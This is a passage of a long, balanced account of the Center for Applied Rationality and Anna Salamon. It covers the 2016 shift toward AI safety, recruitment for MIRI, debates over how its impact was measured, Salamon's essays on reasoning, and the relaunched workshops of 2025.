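CFAR's neutrality was also open to question. Salamon later said that its openness about AI had varied by year. Some early workshops in 2012, when CFAR was still legally part of the Institute, included a class or two on AI safety, which CFAR then dropped. AI risk remained a substantial motive for her, though she thought it was not one for Galef and some others. It influenced whom she admitted and made her want to keep control of the organisation. She also wanted to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the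 light of evidence, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument for AI risk.

One reader disagreed because they had found the argument simple and convincing without any such training. They knew many clever people who could not say what was wrong with it but still didn't take it seriously. They suggested looking for people who already accept unusual conclusions instead of trying to train people to do so. On this view, a workshop might be useful for finding suitable people even if it taught them nothing.

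### Programmes for AI researchers

From about 2015, CFAR ran specialised programmes on AI while keeping the subject out of its standard workshops. The specialised programmes included CFAR for Machine Learning Researchers, the Workshop on AI Safety Strategy, and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which became the AI Summer Fellows Program in 2017. According to a former staff member, CFAR intended the summer programme to lead promising people towards MIRI, and staff also looked for such people at the standard workshops.

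The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, recommended $111,757 for another of these projects. According to *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016), CFAR planned to hold a workshop in 2016 for 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, and teach them the thinking skills most relevant to keeping advanced AI aligned with human values. Staff would then stay in touch with the students and help them collaborate. The budget comes to about $2,500 per student.

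The proposal argued that even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to affect their judgement about alignment. It added that leaders in the field had found that practice in overcoming these biases was crucial to their progress. The research on bias is extensive, but the second claim was the opinion of a small group, many of whom already knew CFAR.

Between 2018 and 2020, CFAR put more of its effort into AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that introduced people from computer science to the AI risk community. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent some of its researchers. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach, including these workshops.

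Salamon thought such programmes made CFAR one of the best places to donate. In a comment on *CFAR 2017 Retrospective*, she wrote that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could offer, because it could aim those at important AI work. The standard workshops charged admission, which helped pay for CFAR's basic operations.

### The change of focus in December 2016

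Salamon (2016) announced a new mission for CFAR in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* on December 3, 2016. CFAR would try to improve how people think, individually and together, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She named three groups: AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and people with a serious interest in how thinking works. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

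Salamon argued that poor collective thinking hurt AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did. Making AI safe is a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if others copied them. CFAR would therefore spread general thinking skills rather than promote its own views on AI strategy. She called the first approach "Brier boosting", after a measure of how accurate predictions are, and the second "signal boosting".

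The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that lower scores are better, so boosting them would be a mistake.

His more serious objection was that the score barely separates very small probabilities. If an event happens, someone who gave it 40% scores 0.11 worse than someone who gave it 50%, which seems reasonable, but someone who gave it one in a million scores only 0.02 worse than someone who gave it 1%. The logarithmic score, −ln(p), gives those last two forecasts 13.8 and 4.6, a much clearer separation. This matters to people who estimate the chances of rare disasters. No scoring rule helps much with extinction, though, since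 nobody would be left to check the forecast, so forecasters have to practise on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

Salamon struggled to describe the new mission. She first added a note saying that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety" but that it would still develop rationality more generally, partly because play helps generate new techniques. She deleted the note after a commenter said the framing mattered. Later that month Stephanie Zolayvar posted a claim about the change for people to discuss, and Salamon replied that it was the wrong question. Salamon's own phrase for CFAR's purpose was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" (Zolayvar, 2016, *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*). She admitted that she hadn't worked out how to put this clearly. She plausibly meant that people have to want the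 truth whatever it turns out to be, because reasoning toward a fixed conclusion is of little use on an unsolved problem.

### The dispute over cause neutrality

Some critics opposed the change because they shared Salamon's concern about AI. They thought a neutral CFAR would attract people whom an open focus on AI would put off. One such person, a participant in that year's May workshop, commented on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that he had come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. He doubted much of MIRI's work on AI but was prepared to be convinced. Others replied that CFAR might gain by attracting fewer people if those people were more relevant to AI safety.

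A lawyer who had attended one of the earliest workshops, in 2011, worried that if CFAR's leaders, students and friends all believed that AI risk mattered most, they would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported this belief. He thought they would also find it hard to notice failure. Anyone can check whether the Earth is getting warmer, but only experts can judge progress on AI safety, and CFAR proposed to train those experts. He was happy for CFAR to run some seminars for AI researchers, but he thought that devoting all of its work to AI safety, instead of half, would gain little and might even increase AI risk.

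Salamon answered critics on December 12 in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She said CFAR would give students all the information they would want, including information the staff thought misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers with any opinion and avoid methods that would be less effective if students understood them. But it would not target all groups evenly, because it was too small to pursue every opportunity.

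The promise about methods is demanding, since most manipulation fails once people can see it. It protects students from deliberate pressure but does less to address the lawyer's worry, because people can be sincere and open and still prefer techniques that lead to their own conclusions. But his fear that CFAR would work only with AI researchers was exaggerated. Salamon had already told another commenter that the public workshops would continue for the time being, with about as much development work as before. She said CFAR valued an independent rationality community and still needed the revenue.

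Supporters of the change thought it would help people coordinate. If everyone in a group knows the others are committed to AI safety, they can make plans that depend on one another, which is harder in an organisation that presents itself as neutral.

Other commenters asked for two organisations. One suggested that CFAR keep its name and general mission while a new body worked on AI, as Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had separated from GiveWell. Salamon guessed there was not enough money or staff for a good independent rationality organisation alongside CFAR. She mentioned that Galef was starting a small spin-off, Convergence, which would run double-crux conversations and have no opinions on AI. The commenter welcomed it but thought its purpose too narrow to replace a neutral CFAR.

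Some donors did leave. The lawyer expected to stop his modest annual donations. Another donor, who had long suspected that CFAR was biased, refused to give it "even 1 cent" and promised to support a neutral replacement more generously. A third liked the new focus and planned to keep donating. The donations CFAR stood to lose were probably small compared with the grant Open Philanthropy had awarded it that July, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists as $1,035,000 over two years.

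Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up" with Smith and Galef in particular, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning, not deliberate deception. By her later account, concern about AI had already influenced admissions and the curriculum while CFAR described itself as cause-neutral. The announcement therefore changed CFAR's public account of its priorities more than it changed Salamon's own priorities.

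### Evidence on recruitment

In its 2017 impact report, CFAR tried to measure its effect on alumni by looking for an "increase in expected impact" and weighting each increase from 0.1 (small) to 10 (very large). On this measure, the programmes focused on AI produced about 3.3 times as much impact as the standard workshops. One reader of the report counted 159 alumni with some increase, including about 22 with very high impact. The reader asked what it took for CFAR to conclude that it had affected someone, and whether the person's own word was enough.

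The weights make the result sensitive to a few judgements. If 20 alumni of a programme each have a small increase, the total is 2, but it rises to 11.9 if a rater judges one of those increases to be very large. Many people had also attended more than one programme, and CFAR had no easy way to divide the credit.

Selection is a bigger problem. CFAR chose people for its AI programmes partly because they looked likely to help with AI safety. If 30 of 100 such people later work in the field, but 25 would have done so anyway, the programme has added five. CFAR found that alumni were more likely to report gains if they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, attended alumni events, or belonged to the rationality or effective altruism communities beforehand. The community around CFAR may have mattered more than the classes, or the people who moved may already have been the most committed. Comparing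 participants with similar applicants whom CFAR had turned away at random would have helped to separate these explanations.

CFAR also asked two friends of each participant about that person before the workshop and again about a year later. This survey relied less on participants' own reports, and friends can notice changes that participants exaggerate or miss. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much participants would have changed in a year anyway.

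In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR’s Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) picked alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk and tried to guess what they would have done without CFAR. Because the alumni were selected for their relevant work, the case studies can show that CFAR sometimes mattered, but not how often.

A defender of CFAR in the 2016 discussion said that the leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had attended CFAR and that CFAR had inspired many of FLI's volunteers. FLI then held a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. If CFAR made this even 5% more likely, its expected contribution was $500,000. But the 5% is an invented figure, and the people involved might well have met without CFAR. Because of FLI's ties to CFAR, its support for Salamon's project was also not a fully independent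 endorsement.

MIRI's hiring is weaker evidence that CFAR brought people into AI safety than it might appear. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) names five new research staff, Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. MIRI ran the AI Summer Fellows Program with CFAR in 2017, but the review does not credit the programme with any of these hires. It does credit a separate summer trial for software engineers with one hire. Tarleton was already writing papers with the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows in 2009, three years before CFAR existed.

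Funders continued to support CFAR. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR had received over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022, in addition to Open Philanthropy's grants. The grants show that people who knew the field well expected CFAR to do good, but they don't measure its past results.

Salamon agreed that recruitment for MIRI had become a large part of CFAR's work. In October 2021 a commenter guessed that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else". Salamon replied that this "was true for the last few years", with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but that "it is not true now". Another participant took her to mean 2018 to 2020. Salamon did not explain how she would measure the 60%. The figure is an estimate of CFAR's purpose in those years, not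 of how many people MIRI hired.

The former staff member gave a compatible account. Between 2015 and 2018, most of CFAR's effort and curriculum had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI, although a few programmes did. AI Risk for Computer Scientists then grew into one of CFAR's two or three most important activities, before the pandemic stopped nearly all of CFAR's public work. Salamon did not expect CFAR to recruit for MIRI in the same way again, because MIRI had ended the research programmes it had needed to hire for.

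## Her writing on how people reason about AI risk, and the workshops since 2025

Salamon had her own reasons for not returning to recruitment. In LessWrong posts between 2010 and 2022, she went from urging people to pursue their goals more systematically to worrying about the effects of such advice and of the alarm about AI that often came with it.

### The steps between a goal and its pursuit

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon (2010) returned to the theme of roles and goals from her 2009 talk. A LessWrong user had imagined a man who wants only to be a great comedian and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. To explain why clever people spend their time like this, Salamon compared the man to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong, and nothing guides the child to the right ones. She argued that most ways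 of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, so failure doesn't need an explanation such as a fear of success.

She listed eight things that people do not do automatically. The comedian might apply them like this:

1. Ask what he is trying to achieve. He wants to earn his living from stand-up.
2. Ask how he could tell whether he is getting there. He decides to count laughs and paid bookings.
3. Become curious about anything that would help.
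4. Gather that information. He asks working comedians how they started.
5. Test many methods, including unfamiliar ones, and record the results. He tries open-mic nights, a writing partner and a class.
6. Put most of his remaining effort into whatever works best.
7. Check that he really wants the goal. He may not want to spend every weekend travelling between clubs.
8. Use his surroundings and company to stay motivated. He joins a group that writes together every week.

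Salamon thought people instead act from habit or impulse, or do something they merely associate with the goal. She guessed that perhaps 5% of people could see the use of these steps once someone pointed them out. Even they wouldn't start taking them, because understanding an idea does not change what a person feels like doing. Someone can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be afraid to step on it. Walking across it often enough may remove the fear, and Salamon hoped people could train their other motives in a similar way.

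One commenter complained that LessWrong users preferred debating biases to the boring trial and error of correcting them. He thought writers on time management were far ahead. CFAR, founded two years later, was an attempt to do that practical work.

### Reality-revealing and reality-masking puzzles

By 2020 Salamon thought this work had side effects. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) distinguished problems that teach people to see more of the world from problems that teach them to see less. Whittling a stick is a reality-revealing puzzle because it teaches a child how wood behaves. Her example of a reality-masking puzzle came from tutoring maths. After some months she realised she had been unconsciously prompting her students to act as if her explanations made sense. She felt rewarded whenever the signs of confusion disappeared, whether or not the student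 had understood, so she was learning to hide her students' difficulties from herself.

The puzzle of how to get people to think seriously about AI risk did the most to shape CFAR. Salamon had talked to a few hundred people who were coming to take the subject seriously, and she compared the process to losing a childhood religion. Believers and atheists agree that it is worth getting up in the morning and fine to care about one's friends. But someone who has always connected these beliefs with God may doubt them for a while after losing faith, and has to find new reasons for them.

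Salamon guessed that AI risk was often more disruptive than this. Some people no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy a cup of cocoa, since the money might help save the world. Others went to the beach with friends as part of a plan to avoid burnout and found they couldn't enjoy it. Some wondered whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high, or decided that a stranger at MIRI must know better than they did what to do with their lives. Her evidence was her own conversations, many with people in or near CFAR, so it can't show how common such reactions are.

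She thought people could recover with help, especially from those who had been through the same thing. Many people told her CFAR had made them confident enough to think about AI, though at least one later told her that this confidence had been a mistake.

CFAR may also have caused some of the trouble. People have habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions, which Salamon called an "epistemic immune system". They admit they don't know when they lack good evidence, they trust their distaste for certain people and ideas, and they pursue many goals at once. The same habits make it easy to dismiss AI risk. If instructors keep the exercises that get participants to take AI seriously, they will probably keep some that work by weakening these habits, which also makes participants easier to convince of false claims.

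An invented example illustrates the downside. Suppose someone hears 100 strange claims, of which five are true, and accepts 40% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. She ends up with two true beliefs and about two false ones. After a workshop, she accepts 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, which gives her four true beliefs and 19 false ones, so most of her new beliefs are wrong.

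CFAR's class on goals used to discourage students from saying "I'm studying for my exam because I'm a college student" and taught them to name the result they wanted instead. Salamon had given much the same advice in 2009 and 2010, but she now thought acting on social roles might be one of the defences people need.

An organisation like CFAR can also damage its own judgement. If its staff treat a participant's agreement as a sign of success, they make the same mistake as a tutor who takes students' nods as a sign of understanding. Salamon gave sales and marketing as an example of a skill that makes it harder for both the customer and the salesperson to see clearly. She guessed that the amount of masking at CFAR was "strategically significant" but not "utterly overwhelming".

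### Whether AI risk is an emergency

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) argued against putting ordinary life on hold because of AI risk. Many people who took the risk seriously had concluded that they should do so. Part of her case was that skipping a night's sleep may help someone with a deadline in five hours but will not help someone with a year's work to do.

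The other part was about knowledge. A woman who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows the money will solve her problem. Someone who doesn't know what would solve a problem should keep up their general abilities, since any of them might prove useful. Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of greatest risk from AI was two years away or more than thirty. She relied mainly on the point about knowledge, because she thought nobody had a reliable plan for making AI safe.

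She therefore wanted people to keep their friendships and serious hobbies, learn science and engineering well beyond AI, and practise finishing projects of any kind. She opposed giving up plans for a family because of AI, though she called this the hardest of her opinions to justify. She did not object to people changing their lives after a fright, provided the changes built up their abilities. Someone who lives on stimulants and has no time to exercise or read a textbook is instead using up abilities they will need later.

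In the comments, Salamon added a reason to distrust alarming messages in general. A message that tells people to drop everything and spread the word will spread further than a calmer one, whether or not it is true, and people in a hurry check it less carefully. She suggested treating demands for urgent action with some of the suspicion people have of requests for money.

Shlegeris, by then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the best case against her. He argued that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. He thought, without much confidence, that such a person might do the most good by trying the 60-hour week, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field permanently. He found this especially plausible if many more people will work on AI safety later, since that would make an hour of work worth more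 now than in the future.

Whether burning out does more good than working at a steady pace depends heavily on how quickly the value of work falls. Suppose one person works 60 hours a week for two years and then quits, while another works 35 hours a week for twenty years. If an hour of work loses half its value every year, the first person contributes 60 × (1 + 0.5) = 90 units and the second about 35 × 2 = 70. If it loses a tenth, the totals are 114 and 307. The first person contributes more only if the value falls by more than about 35% a year.

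Salamon agreed with Shlegeris about a world in which a single engineering project mattered and would be over in a year or two, but she did not think the actual world was like that. New researchers become more productive with experience, which roughly offsets the growth of the field. In 2009 she had told herself that she would need to work hard for only five or ten years, because after that her share of the effort would be negligible, but her share still wasn't negligible. Someone whom one project turns down can also be useful elsewhere. Because the field was confused about what would work, it needed people with enough energy left to notice that a project made no sense.

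She was right that the decisive period was more than two years away. Anyone who burned out by mid-2024 was not there to help in 2025 and 2026. But another commenter pointed out that if an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair helps with AI more than another hour thinking about AI, someone should be able to explain how. Salamon had given good reasons to avoid exhaustion, but much weaker ones for thinking that hobbies are the best use of a healthy person's spare hours.

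### Her explanation of CFAR's limits

In another post from 2022, *Comment reply*, Salamon wrote that CFAR had got less far than she might have hoped towards an "art of rationality" that helps people make progress on hard problems such as AI risk. Her main guess was that CFAR had run into much the same obstacles as earlier self-help movements.

CFAR needed some outside problem to test its techniques, the way fighting quickly tests a boxer's. Salamon called this a "reality tether" and had hoped that AI safety would serve as one, but in her view it did not do so well enough. CFAR kept or dropped classes based largely on whether staff and participants found them convincing, and much less on whether they led to lasting progress on anything else. People also had motives besides learning, such as wanting to belong or to impress an instructor.

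Salamon had particular doubts about "internal double crux", a technique in which a person treats two conflicting parts of their own mind as the two sides of a disagreement. She suspected that the more articulate side often won even when it was wrong. For example, someone who feels uneasy about a new job but can't say why might argue themselves into taking it.

Salamon ran CFAR for much of its history and knew it well, but she had no comparison that could separate the causes in her diagnosis from others. Some evidence fits her account. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, often because it recruited for MIRI, so its income did not depend much on whether the techniques worked. One reader, though, remembered CFAR explicitly teaching people not to use internal double crux to override their feelings in this way.

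Readers of *Comment reply* proposed other explanations. One blamed CFAR's surroundings more than CFAR itself. He argued that rationality training needs quick feedback, and that work on AI risk provides even less of it than teaching does. He added that people in the San Francisco Bay Area are unusually good at producing persuasive ideas and raising money for them, which may make it a bad place to develop such training. Salamon defended combining the training with work on AI. She replied that research on the nature of intelligence does sometimes give usable feedback, and that it had improved CFAR's classes.

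Another reader had hoped for tests of rationality that are hard to cheat on and predict success elsewhere. Someone familiar with CFAR answered that many people had looked into this briefly, found it hard and turned to something else. Without such a test, nobody can say how much CFAR achieved, so it is hard to explain why it did not achieve more. One former participant did say that the workshops had permanently strengthened their sense of agency, and guessed that this might be true of some others but not of most.

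### CFAR's return

On September 25, 2025, CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California from November 5 to 9 and one near Austin, Texas, from January 21 to 25, 2026. It also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the" Center, because it no longer wanted to look like the only official center for the subject. Commenters found the new name awkward in conversation, and CFAR soon said people needed to use it only when convenient.

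Salamon introduced the announcement by saying that CFAR was emerging from about five years of hibernation. CFAR had stopped its regular programme in 2020, after about sixty retreats. During this break, in the autumn of 2022, it ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic, and it dates its previous mainline, or standard, workshop to that year. In June 2025 it tried out new material at a short workshop in Berkeley, which it advertised with the words "We're not dead!"

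Salamon planned about four mainline workshops for 2026, and CFAR scheduled one for September 30 to October 4. The format has hardly changed. About 25 guests spend four and a half days in a shared house, with roughly eight hours of classes a day. They pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, and can ask for a refund two weeks after returning home. The instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and it also means they could admit the project was failing without losing their livelihood.

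About two-thirds of the teaching consists of older classes. One covers trigger-action plans, which tie an intended action to a specific cue, such as taking the stairs whenever one sees the lift. Most of the new third is about "honoring who-ness", where who-ness is what CFAR also calls pride or ego. These classes are about working with a person's sense of being the author of their own life, instead of treating the mind as a machine to adjust. Participants look at where they get the energy for difficult work and how pride in craftsmanship improves it. They may also log the times their own reactions surprise them.

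The older CFAR tried to help people achieve the goals they could state, which was also the aim of Salamon's eight steps from 2010. The new CFAR still wants people to form true beliefs, but it pays more attention to what gives them pride and morale. For example, a student might say she wants a doctorate but be excited only when she is building furniture. The older CFAR would have taught her to plan her thesis better, while the new classes would give more weight to her excitement about building furniture.

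### AI and recruiting at the new workshops

Salamon wrote in December 2025 that CFAR no longer chooses its activities for their effect on AI. It does not aim to recruit people for AI safety or persuade them to support particular AI policies. CFAR has thus abandoned the focus she announced in 2016. She said that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety" and called the matter complicated.

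Salamon says she was frightened about AI all the time at the earlier workshops. She was most interested in participants who might do good safety research, give money or spread CFAR's culture, and was too tired to learn much from the others. Now she tries not to influence people unless she is equally willing to let them change her.

She saw signs of success at the November workshop. On the fourth day, participants spent three and a half hours on "Questing", in which two people take turns of about ten minutes working on any problem they like while the other helps as directed. Participants rated it above every other activity, whereas similar exercises in the past had left many feeling hurried or attacked. Jack Carroll, an instructor, used to hide from participants outside class because of pressure to represent CFAR and its skills. In November, Carroll no longer felt that pressure and found the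 participants easy to like. These are the impressions of staff who wanted the change to work, after one full workshop.

A man in rural Spain who helped at CFAR's online test sessions found much of the material confusing and could not always tell it apart from therapy, though he still hoped to attend a workshop in Europe. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with techniques to teach is trying to influence students, however friendly the format, and wanted CFAR to say which parts were open to discussion.

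By giving up recruitment, CFAR also lost its best argument for donations. The November workshop lost about $28,400. At the end of December CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and Salamon thought it needed another $200,000 or so to get comfortably through 2026. If the new approach could not pay for itself, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old approach.

The workshops can affect AI development even if they don't cover AI. One former participant commented on the 2025 announcement that a CFAR workshop ten years earlier had finally got him to study how to advance AI capabilities, which he now regarded as harmful.

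### Sabien's objection

Duncan Sabien worked for CFAR until 2019, was its longtime curriculum director and wrote its handbook. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, he said he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said he had seen that certain staff members did not reliably put participants first. They had various agendas, often undisclosed and not only about AI, and a participant's interests might come second, third or lower. He thought that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem. He would not name the staff or describe incidents, but said some of the same people were still there.

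Salamon disagreed. "I did and do feel a duty of care," she wrote. She said she had generally told participants when she had an agenda that affected them individually, such as recruiting for AI safety. The mistake she had been trying to correct, which she calls "narrative syncing", concerned how CFAR got groups to adopt a shared account of things, not neglect of her duties to individuals.

A former colleague who had worked on AI Risk for Computer Scientists, the workshops that recruited for MIRI, largely supported her. The workshops' recruitment purpose was stated openly on the website, and he knew of no participant whom staff had exploited. But about a quarter of the programme was Circling, a group practice of very personal conversation. Staff might spend days in these conversations with someone, then quickly decide in a meeting that the person was not good enough to hire.

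This kind of openness answers only part of Sabien's complaint. Another commenter noted that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, and Salamon accepted that this might be true. Without details, outsiders can't check the rest of what Sabien said. But his own figure of 5% could still mean a serious problem, since it amounts to about 95 of the roughly 1,900 attendances at CFAR's longer programmes between 2012 and 2020.

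Salamon did give figures on one kind of harm, manic or psychotic episodes. Among about 1,800 people who had attended for at least four and a half days, she knew of two who had a full episode during a workshop or shortly afterwards, one of whom had taken cannabis there. She also knew of one episode among people who had signed up but not yet attended. The numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk, and she could count only the cases she had heard about. CFAR advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask a psychiatrist first.

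She also admitted that she had harmed some people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them were not participants in standard workshops, and many were desperate to help with AI safety. She suspects, too, that the old workshops subtly damaged a number of people's skills and outlook in ways that neither they nor the staff could easily see. She expects some of this to happen again, though she hopes less often, and still believes that the workshops do more good than harm.
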